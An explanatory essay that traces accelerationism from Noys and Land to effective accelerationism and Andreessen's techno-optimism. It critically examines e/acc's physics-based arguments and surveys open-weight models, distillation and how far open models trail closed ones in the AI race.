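# Accelerationism, Open Models and the AI Race

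## What accelerationism, the AI race and open models are

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up technological and economic change, or at least stop holding it back. Philosophers on the left and the right developed the early versions, mostly in arguments about capitalism. Since 2022, the word has mostly been associated with people who build, fund or write about artificial intelligence and want it to advance as fast as possible. The best known of them call their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

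The AI race is the competition among developers, and among states, to have the most capable AI first. Accelerationists often cite it as a reason not to slow down. Open models are AI models that anyone can download, run and alter. Many accelerationists favour them, but a person can want open models without wanting faster AI, and a company can develop AI as fast as possible without making its models open.

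### The word before 2022

The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys coined the term accelerationism to criticise a strand of radical thought that treated the destructive side of capitalism as an opportunity. He used the word in a 2008 blog post, *Accelerationism*, two years before *The Persistence of the Negative*, the book to which histories usually date it. Its proponents reasoned that if capitalism breeds the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should want more of it, and the worse things get, the better. Noys traced the idea to three French books of the 1970s, all listed in Monoskop's bibliography of the movement, *Accelerationism*: *Anti-Oedipus* by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, *Libidinal Economy* by Jean-François Lyotard and *Symbolic Exchange and Death* by Jean Baudrillard. Noys himself sympathised with Walter Benjamin, who had suggested that a revolution might be humanity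 reaching for the emergency brake.

The version of accelerationism that matters most for AI came from Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until 1998. In the 1990s Land and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a small group that mixed French philosophy with science fiction, dance music and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Land gave a talk called "Meltdown" in 1994, which the group later published. Its most famous sentence is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

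Land's 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains the reasoning behind that sentence more clearly. A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring a room back to the set temperature when it drifts. In positive feedback, each change produces a larger one. Land holds that modern history runs on a positive loop, in which commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and the whole process becomes more automatic with every turn. In his account, the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and people build it and keep it running only for a time. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," Land writes. He also argues that because the process keeps getting faster while thinking and deciding still take time, institutions find that the moment for a decision has passed before they have made it.

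Land's account is closer to prophecy than to a testable theory, because he gives no measure of the loop's speed and does not say what would count as evidence against it. It is also odd as a programme, since there is little point in urging anyone to speed up a process that nobody can steer. His essay reads more like a description of a process out of control than a call to action. Later accelerationists, who do want investors and governments to act, had to find reasons for acting elsewhere.

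Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out a left-wing version of accelerationism in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), which the website Critical Legal Thinking published. Cunningham (2015) observes in *A Marxist heresy?* that the manifesto turned a critic's label into one that accelerationists used for themselves. Williams and Srnicek agree with Land that capitalism has driven technology forward, but they reject most of what he concludes from that. They think he confuses speed with acceleration. In their view, a society can move very fast in a fixed direction, but real acceleration includes the freedom to choose the direction.

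They argue that by 2013 capitalism had started to hold technology back, with companies fighting over patents and bringing out marginally better gadgets. Work had also spread into every hour of life, they say, although John Maynard Keynes had forecast in 1930 that the working day would shrink to three hours. They propose keeping the machinery of modern capitalism, from logistics networks to economic modelling, and using planning to direct it toward common ends. As an example of the right spirit, they cite Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile in the early 1970s to help run a national economy with computers, though they admit that it did not succeed. They insist that technology is necessary for this but never sufficient, and that political struggle is needed too.

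The two camps disagree about whether technological progress can be separated from capitalism. Williams and Srnicek's position requires that it can. Land calls the distinction wholly artificial, because he thinks anything able to feed acceleration consistently will turn out to be capital. This is a weak argument, since it makes his conclusion true by definition, but his view has held up better as a political forecast. Land wrote in 2017 that left accelerationism had dissolved back into traditional socialist politics, and Noys, a critic of Land, agrees in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that the movement has faded, especially on the left. Noys sees e/acc as its surviving descendant. E/acc borrows from Land but wants technology to serve a grander end, the spread of consciousness through the universe.

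It is hard to establish how much Land himself matters to people in the industry. When an interviewer from Compact magazine asked him about a commentator's claim that his ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley", he said that he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there.

Far-right extremists also use the word accelerationism, for violence meant to hasten social collapse, and that is a different thing.

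### Who is racing, and for what

Three American companies sell the strongest closed models in late 2026: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Amazon also build large models, as do several Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The Chinese firms are known mostly for models that anyone can download. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, counts only four substantial sellers of closed models and describes the open field as far more crowded.

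Capability is the most visible prize in the AI race, and leads in it tend to be narrow. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many test results into one score, the Intelligence Index. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stood at 58 on 23 October 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came next with 55, ahead of one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot had also overtaken the latest models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta.

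Customers consider price as well as capability when they choose a model. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens it produced (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. According to Interconnects AI, many people keep paying for the most intelligent model because it can do things no other model can, but costs fall steeply for any task that an open model has learned to do. A company can therefore stay in business with a model that trails the best one, which is one way the word "race" is misleading.

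Developers also compete for the people who know how to train such models, and those people move between companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, recalls that Meta's research laboratory had to overcome an "exodus" to Mistral, a French start-up, before it released its Llama 2 model in 2023. Developers need capital too, because chips and data centres cost a great deal and must be paid for before they bring in revenue. A place near the top of the rankings helps a developer persuade both investors and customers.

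AI developers also compete for the favour of governments, which decide who may buy the most advanced chips, award large contracts and write the rules on safety and liability. Governments are in a race of their own, chiefly between the United States and China, but commercial rivalries do not always follow national lines. American companies lead in closed models, while a Chinese company leads in open ones. An American developer can present itself in Washington as the country's contender against China even when its main commercial rival is another American company based in its own city.

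### What a developer can keep or give away

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust gradually during training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. To produce weights, a developer needs data, which is mostly text, and code to clean the data and run the training. Running the finished model also takes code. The developer can publish or withhold the weights, data and code separately, so "open" has come to mean several things.

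The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without asking permission. They can also train it further, which changes how it behaves and may remove the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. Most people who use the biggest models, however, will rent them from a company that has the hardware. Even at one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about three terabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary computer.

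An open-source model comes with more than its weights. The usual standard is *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which the Open Source Initiative issued in 2024. The organisation had long maintained the accepted definition of open-source software, but that definition did not apply directly to AI. It requires programmers to publish source code in the form another programmer would prefer to modify, and when the organisation began work on the new definition, nobody could say with confidence what that form was for an AI system.

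The answer that the Open Source Initiative settled on begins with four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer must release three things:

- the weights and other settings;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
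- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information means a full description of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and labelled it. The developer must list all the public data and where to find it, and all the data that others can get from third parties, including for a fee. Yann Dietrich said the definition did not necessarily require developers to make all the data available (InfoQ, 2024).

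That is the main complaint against the definition. Critics say that data is the real source of a model, so a model without its data is like a program without its source code. An article in All Things Open argues that the comparison fails because source code gives a computer explicit instructions, which a compiler turns directly into the program, while training data shapes a model only indirectly, through patterns. The definition also allows for data that a developer cannot share. For example, a developer may have the right to train on medical records but not to publish them.

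Both sides have a point, and which has the stronger case depends on the freedom in question. The weights are usually enough for modifying a model, since people adapt models by training the existing weights further and rarely start again from the data. The critics have a stronger case when it comes to studying a model. A researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training often needs to search the data itself rather than rely on a description of it.

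In everyday use the standard is much looser. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" if its licence is one that the Open Source Initiative has approved for software. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 under such a licence, meets RedMonk's standard but not the Initiative's standard for AI, because DeepSeek published neither the full training code nor a complete account of the data. Most models that journalists and companies call open source are, like R1, open-weight models.

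### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires only the teacher's answers, so it works even when the teacher's weights are secret. A developer sends a strong teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker student on the resulting pairs. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program shifts the student's weights slightly to make the token the teacher chose more probable. After enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would, including on questions that were not in the training set.

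DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and used it to help train six much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The small models learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that R1 had produced, and became far better at mathematics and programming. One of them also beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions.

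In that case DeepSeek owned the teacher model. But the method needs only the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can buy from the seller of a closed model. A follower in the AI race can therefore learn from a leader's model without seeing its weights, which is one reason a lead in capability is hard to keep. Whether a developer may do this to a competitor is fiercely disputed.

### How far the open models trail

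*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Each open-weight model's lag is how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323, a lag of 177 days. The best closed model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

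The lag grows by a day with every day that passes without a better open model. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November it stood at 64 days, which is short by the standard of earlier releases:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
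| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend. Meta was about as close to the frontier in the summer of 2024 as Moonshot was in the autumn of 2026.

Other measures show a similar or larger gap. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months on its own capability index since January 2026. It compares the difference in score to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The choice of tests affects the estimate more than the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those whose questions the testers keep private. Such a difference would be expected if developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known tests, or if the public questions were in the training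 data. Three months is therefore probably nearer the low end of the plausible range.

The gap can also change quickly. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points below the top of the Intelligence Index. By early December, it trailed the leading closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models had come out in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions, so part of the increase may come from different tests.

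These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the open models are further behind than any of the figures show.

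## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew out of live audio conversations on Twitter. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, took part anonymously as Based Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. In May 2022 he and three other pseudonymous users, including bayeslord, published a newsletter setting out the idea. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes a mixed reception. Several people asked what e/acc was, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the newsletter's writers "absolutely bonkers".

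Verdon explained his motives in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with fellow physicist Stephen Hsu. He had felt watched at Google, and he wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his employer or status. The name was a reply to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Verdon thought this fear had no serious opposition in the Bay Area, so he deliberately took the position furthest from it. He calls Jezos an "instrumental character" and says that a hundred short tweets a day reach far more people than one careful post. His longer texts are therefore a better guide to what he believes than his slogans.

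*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), the movement's main text, dates from 10 July 2022 and sets out what it calls a "physics-first view" of the movement. Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Jezos, wrote his share in the two weeks before he founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. In 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and that December Forbes revealed that Jezos was Verdon. Later that month Verdon appeared under his own name on Fridman's popular podcast, where Fridman introduced him as the movement's creator (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Andreessen, who called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", and detractors who called the account "unhinged".

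Nobody knows how many adherents e/acc has, because it has no formal membership and anyone can add the label to a profile. Verdon, who is not a neutral observer, told Hsu that founders in San Francisco lean toward e/acc while people across the bay in Berkeley tend to worry about AI. Known adherents include investors with a great deal of money and influence.

### The argument in five steps

Jezos once told the builders of AI that they were making an artificial god in the human image, while e/acc was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us". The 2022 essay contains the reasoning behind that line, as a list of short points that its authors describe as "quickly put together". With the gaps filled in, it goes like this:

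1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into structures that capture more of that energy and give more of it off as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are structures of this kind.
3. When a civilisation uses more energy, it is therefore moving in the direction in which the universe already tends.
4. People ought to go along with that tendency and speed it up.
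5. Nobody can know in advance which new forms will do best, so central control of AI blocks the search for them.

Effective accelerationists conclude that governments should let AI developers work as fast as they can. Their argument relies on two terms from physics, entropy and free energy. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as the energy in fuel or sunlight.

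### What the physics supports

Jezos and bayeslord take their starting point from Jeremy England, an American physicist who studies how lifelike order can arise in ordinary matter. England builds on a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. Imagine some molecules in water that an outside force keeps pushing around. They go through a change and give off an amount of heat, Q. Crooks's theorem compares the probability of that change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

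P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If the change gives off heat equal to 10 kT, it is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reversal. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. Molecules that are constantly pushed can accumulate such changes until they look well suited to absorbing energy from that particular push. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

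He also worked out the least entropy that self-copying must produce. If something copies itself at a rate g, and the copies fall apart by the same process in reverse at a rate d, each act of copying must raise total entropy by at least k ln(g/d). This minimum is higher for things that copy themselves faster and last longer, but exceeding it brings no benefit. A bacterium that gives off ten times as much heat as it must does not multiply any faster as a result.

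Jezos and bayeslord claim more than this. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. The exponential in the theorem compares how likely a change is with how likely its reversal is, but they use it to compare different futures. To compare two outcomes from the same starting point, England also has to account for how much energy each outcome stores and how easy it is to reach. Either factor can outweigh the heat released. A tank of petrol would release far more heat by burning than by sitting in a garage, yet it can sit there for years because the reaction has no easy way to begin without a spark. Thermodynamics determines which changes are possible but not how fast they happen, which is a problem for a movement concerned with speed.

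(The essay attributes the principle to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No theorem has that name. It runs together three separate results, though nothing in the argument depends on the slip.)

The step from molecules to markets is looser still. The essay treats companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the most useful of them. This idea comes from Land, whom the essay credits. The analogy has some merit, since prices carry information that no single person holds. But *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post about e/acc's use of England's work, describes the claim as a single thermodynamic principle that covers even "life-like super-organisms, like countries or markets". England's mathematics concerns heat that passes between a physical system and its surroundings,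 and does not extend to countries or markets. Competition between firms rewards profit, and because energy costs money, a steelmaker that burns less fuel than a rival with the same product tends to win.

In 2026 Verdon gave a better version of the argument, talking less about producing entropy and more about persistence. He told Hsu that anything that lasts has to keep capturing free energy to maintain and repair itself, and has to become smarter to cope with surroundings that keep changing. The first part is true of every living thing, but it does not follow that using more energy makes a thing last longer. Bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years on very little energy, and some of those deep underground use almost none.

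Verdon also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and is preparing papers with people from Friston's laboratory. Friston uses "free energy" to mean a different quantity, which measures how badly an organism's expectations fit what its senses report. In his theory organisms keep this quantity low, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible. Verdon says that the two go together. That may be true, but he would have to show it with more than the shared name.

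What remains of the physics is modest. Growth in energy use is compatible with thermodynamics, and so is a civilisation that stops growing.

### Climbing the Kardashev scale

E/acc measures progress on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned it into a formula, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10^16 watts and a Type II civilisation 10^26, roughly a quarter of the output of the Sun. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which puts it at 0.73.

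Type I is therefore 500 times today's level. With growth of 3% a year, the number of years n solves 1.03^n = 500, so n is ln 500 / ln 1.03, or about 210. The same calculation with other growth rates gives:

| Annual growth in energy use | Years to Type I | Years to Type II |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,480 |
| 3% | 210 | 990 |
| 10% | 65 | 310 |

World energy use has grown by a little under 2% a year since 1990 and has never sustained growth close to 10% for decades. Raising annual growth from 3% to 10% would bring Type I forward by about 145 years.

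Heat becomes an obstacle long before a civilisation reaches Type II. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a Type I civilisation's 10^16 watts, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to about 20 watts per square metre. That is several times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. The civilisation could avoid most of this heating only by running on sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, or by moving its industry into space. Verdon prefers space, and wants to put much of the world's computing on a Dyson swarm, a vast number of satellites around the Sun, partly to ease the strain on the Earth.

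Power is also an odd thing to value for its own sake, because a civilisation that heats empty buildings scores higher than one that insulates them. Verdon deals with this by multiplying the watts a civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. He calls the product, the total intelligence of civilisation, "the ultimate good", and hopes that his own chips will improve intelligence per watt ten-thousandfold. This goal is more attractive, but physicists have no unit for intelligence, so the measure loses the objectivity that was supposed to be its advantage over talk of happiness and suffering.

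Verdon also wants to maximise how long civilisation persists, a goal that could justify slowing AI development. Suppose that civilisation could last a million years, and that a ten-year pause in AI development would raise its chance of doing so by one percentage point. The pause would delay development by ten years but add 10,000 years to civilisation's lifespan on average. Anyone who cares about how long civilisation lasts should therefore accept a large delay for a small improvement in safety. Verdon would deny that a pause improves safety. In his interview with Hsu, he argues that slowing down is the dangerous course, because a stagnant world might fall under a permanent tyranny or lack the technology to deflect an asteroid. He could be right, but that dispute is about the probabilities of different disasters, which thermodynamics cannot settle.

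### From what happens to what ought to happen

Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". Even if the universe does tend toward civilisations that use more energy, it does not follow that people ought to promote them. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts cannot establish what people ought to do without some value as a premise. A reader made the same point in a comment on the essay, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe, and instead lectures her about how the nitrogen in her body will feed new life. The science in the lecture could be correct without being a reason to let her die.

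A shift in the essay's wording makes the gap harder to see. In its early points, matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy. By the time the "will of the universe" appears, civilisations convert free energy "to utility", which is something people already want. The essay contains no argument for the change. One contributor to *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, an early discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspected that a hard-core adherent would accept the unwelcome conclusion that the universe wants entropy and that the human wish for love and friendship is a rebellion against it.

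Verdon's own answer, which he gave to Hsu, is that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of persistence. Pain indicates that an animal might die, and heartbreak indicates a lower chance of passing on its genes. He reasons that people should therefore aim at persistence directly, because otherwise they will end up chasing the signals through slot machines, drugs and endless short videos.

Verdon has a fair point about slot machines, and many philosophers agree that pleasure cannot be the only good. But explaining where feelings came from does not settle what they are worth. A doctor who gives morphine to a dying patient does not help anyone persist. Almost everyone thinks she has done something good, and his account does not easily explain why.

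He also makes a more practical case, "accelerate or die". He argues that people, companies and countries that reject new technology will lose out to those that adopt it, so anyone who wants a place in the future should join in. This is advice to people who already want to persist, so it doesn't require the universe to have a will, and it is often sound. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that progress is inevitable. He says nobody can stop progress, yet he spends his time fighting people he fears will stop it. The two are consistent only if progress is inevitable somewhere but not everywhere, in which case the argument is about losing to a rival and doesn't need the physics.

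### Whether humans have a place in it

E/acc's founders wrote in 2022 that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to them whether minds run on cells or on silicon. They think that consciousness will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The libertarian Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025) introduced e/acc to the society's audience as a path for "human progress". That description leaves out the movement's most disputed part, its indifference to whether minds remain biological.

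The founders do care about consciousness, as a contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong discussion, points out. The contributor traces the real disagreement to a single line of the essay, where the founders tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning machines that are clever but feel nothing, because conscious machines would outcompete them. The founders offer no evidence for this beyond their guess that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes some threshold. If that guess is wrong, e/acc could succeed completely and fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences, which would be a catastrophe by its founders' own standards.

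Hsu raised the objection that some people do not care how wonderful their successors are if those successors replace them. Verdon replied that he understood, since evolution has made every creature want its own kind to continue, but that humans cannot stay the same. If they never change, he argued, they will gradually become unfit for a changing world and die out. He expects some humans to redesign their own genes with AI's help, others to merge with machines, and some minds to be wholly artificial, and he says he is "at peace" with that. He hopes for a symbiosis in which people and machines look after each other's interests, and he warns that a culture bent on destroying machines would provoke the war its members fear.

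This is e/acc's best reply, and part of it is convincing. No species stays the same forever, and most people would not object to descendants who lived longer and thought more clearly. But an argument for gradual change that people choose does not justify rapid replacement that they do not choose. "Accelerate or die" also protects individuals less than it appears to, because if machines turn out to be better than people at everything that competition rewards, people who speed up the machines will be replaced sooner themselves.

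Land said much the same thing, but he sees humanity as a temporary host of the process, expects humans to vanish, and does not ask anyone to welcome what comes next. Verdon calls himself "Landian" in believing that capitalism is literally a kind of artificial intelligence, but he thinks the outcome can be good and invites people to take part in it. He hopes humans will find a role, though neither he nor Land gives any reason to keep them once they stop being useful.

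### Whether decentralisation follows

The last step of the argument is about who should control AI, and it draws on biology and control theory rather than physics. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic society, that information decays as it travels up a hierarchy, and that whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls everything below it. They also cite the British statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members.

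Two groups of companies can illustrate the theorem. They start out the same size, but one grows by 10% a year and the other by 30%. Together they grow by 20% in the first year and 20.8% in the second, because the faster companies make up more of the total. If every company had grown by 20%, the average would have stayed at 20%. So variety speeds up improvement, as long as the winners' share grows and the losers' share shrinks. But Fisher's "fitness" means only success in multiplying, and his theorem applies to populations whose members can fail without bringing down the rest.

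Hsu raised that last problem on behalf of people who worry about AI. He suggested that they would accept as much variety as possible if someone reduced the small chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the same rare extremes that bring disasters also bring the great inventions. He compared cautious people to savers who stay out of the stock market and never grow rich.

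The comparison works against him. Consider an investor who has a 90% chance each year of doubling her money and a 10% chance of losing all of it. Her average return is 80% a year, yet after ten years she has only a 35% chance of having any money left. In an economy with thousands of investors, others carry on when she goes bankrupt, but humanity has no replacement. People can also cut off one end of the range and keep the other. Aviation regulators, for example, have made crashes very rare, and engineers still design new aircraft. E/acc's adherents can reply that AI carries no serious risk of ruin, which would answer the objection, but neither Fisher's theorem nor England's work has any bearing on whether that is true.

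Biology does not clearly favour decentralisation either. The trillions of cells in a human body are tightly limited in how they can compete with one another, and cancer develops when some escape those limits. Evolution has produced both loose populations and tightly regulated bodies. A single world government could in principle capture more energy than a thousand rival companies, and would then count as the better civilisation on the Kardashev scale.

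The most persuasive case for decentralisation in Verdon's interview is political and doesn't rely on physics. He and Hsu reason that stopping everyone from building advanced AI would require an authority with power over every large computer on Earth, and that such power attracts the people least fit to hold it. Even an honest founder might lose control of his company to someone worse. Verdon would prefer many AI systems of roughly equal strength, spread through open models, and a constitutional right to computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* is by a self-described "radical libertarian at heart" who likes the politics of e/acc but is more moderate in practice.

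Fear of concentrated power does not necessarily justify maximum speed, either. In 2026, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, whose hosts said Buterin favored more care because he wanted to avoid concentrated power.

Verdon told Hsu that he used to want no central control at all but now thinks that "a balance is important". His model for this is a central bank, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He still wants no regulation of AI until people understand how the technology works. Land would see a difficulty with waiting, because if the process moves faster than institutions can think, there may be nothing left for them to decide by the time they understand it.

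## Techno-optimism and the argument from the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen reaches many of Verdon's conclusions without any physics. He helped write Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which invests in AI companies. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) in June 2023 because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Fortune (Shin, 2023). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) followed in October and gave his position its name. Techno-optimism is the view that technology and markets solve most human problems and that slowing them costs lives. The manifesto's "patron saints" include Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land. The firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss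 it.

Techno-optimists make an economic argument against delaying AI. They hold that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that growth pays for almost everything else people value. In their view, AI multiplies intelligence, which produces technology, so AI will speed up growth and save lives, and more people will die if it is delayed. They also believe that markets will correct developers' mistakes sooner than officials would, and that people who call for regulation are either frightened or hoping to shut out competitors.

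### Growth and intelligence

Andreessen says growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, only technology can keep an economy growing forever. Few economists would dispute this as an account of why people are richer than their ancestors. His claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is harder to defend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes from a school of economics that wants rich countries to stop treating growth as a goal. It argues that once people have met their needs, extra income does little for their wellbeing, and that growth is hard to separate from environmental damage.

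They acknowledge, though, that billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs, and the case for growth remains strong for those people. In rich countries, the dispute depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which also affects how much risk is worth taking for AI.

Andreessen cites research showing that more intelligent people do better in almost every area of life, and infers that AI will bring everyone the same benefits. But some of the advantage is relative. A clever applicant gets a job because she is cleverer than the others, and if AI helps all the applicants equally, there is still only one job. His case is stronger for inventions, since a cure that one person finds can work for everyone. However, Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the first essay, objects that Andreessen lists what intelligence has achieved but omits the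 weapons it has produced.

Estimates of how much AI will add to growth, as collected by O'Neill and colleagues, range from a few per cent of world output over a decade to explosive growth. The low estimates assume that AI spreads slowly through the economy, and they cover only what models of roughly GPT-4's ability can do, so they are less useful now that far more capable models exist. The high estimates assume that machines will take over most human work. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) notes that optimists and people who want a pause agree that AI is enormously powerful, while a third camp, many of them academics, dismisses both views as hype. Andreessen's expectation that AI will transform the world makes it harder for him to maintain that it is "a computer program like any other".

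### Whether markets can correct the mistakes

Andreessen takes his trust in markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. A company that makes something bad loses customers and must improve or close, while a government office can keep a bad rule for decades. His best example is nuclear power, which could have replaced coal and which he blames excessive caution for holding back. Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear power stations have. People blame regulators for accidents they allow but rarely for benefits they prevent, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious.

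But losing customers disciplines a company only when the customers themselves are harmed. Drivers bought leaded petrol for half a century because it made engines run better, while the lead harmed children who breathed the exhaust, and it was governments that got rid of it. Markets also learn by trial and error, which cannot work for an AI that kills everyone. Regulators have no experience of such a disaster either, as Andreessen could reply, but they can require all companies to run tests before a release, even when a company that tested alone would lose ground to its rivals.

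Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate is an average over past innovations in American business, so it is a poor guide to a technology with a small chance of an enormous loss. It also supports public subsidy, which Andreessen does not propose. The usual argument for subsidy is that companies will invest too little in the most useful technologies if they keep so little of the benefit.

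Markets also determine which technologies people develop at all. They serve people who can pay, so a treatment for baldness may attract more investment than one for a disease that affects poor farmers. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast with a colleague at the firm, Andreessen explains why he thinks the future of AI should be left to the free market. O'Neill and colleagues find such trust in markets more worrying than accelerationists' faith in technology, and call it "blind faith in markets to guide technological development". (They are criticizing effective accelerationism, but the claims they list are from the manifesto.) Williams and Srnicek made a similar complaint when they distinguished speed from the freedom to choose a direction.

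Andreessen's own examples support the critics. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, the internet and vaccines. Foundations and governments paid for much of the Green Revolution, the US defence department funded the network from which the internet grew, and governments ordered Covid vaccines in advance. He also praises a government plan, Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000.

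O'Neill and colleagues would go much further, capping resource use and having society run the AI industry as a commons. They would then face Hayek's question of how anyone could know enough to set the caps. The vaccine orders suggest a less drastic answer, in which the public chooses the goal and pays for results while companies compete over how to achieve them.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in the 1980s for an alliance that neither side admits to. Baptists support a ban on selling alcohol because they think drinking is wicked, and bootleggers support it because they profit from selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that protect them from start-ups and open-source projects. He argues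 that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

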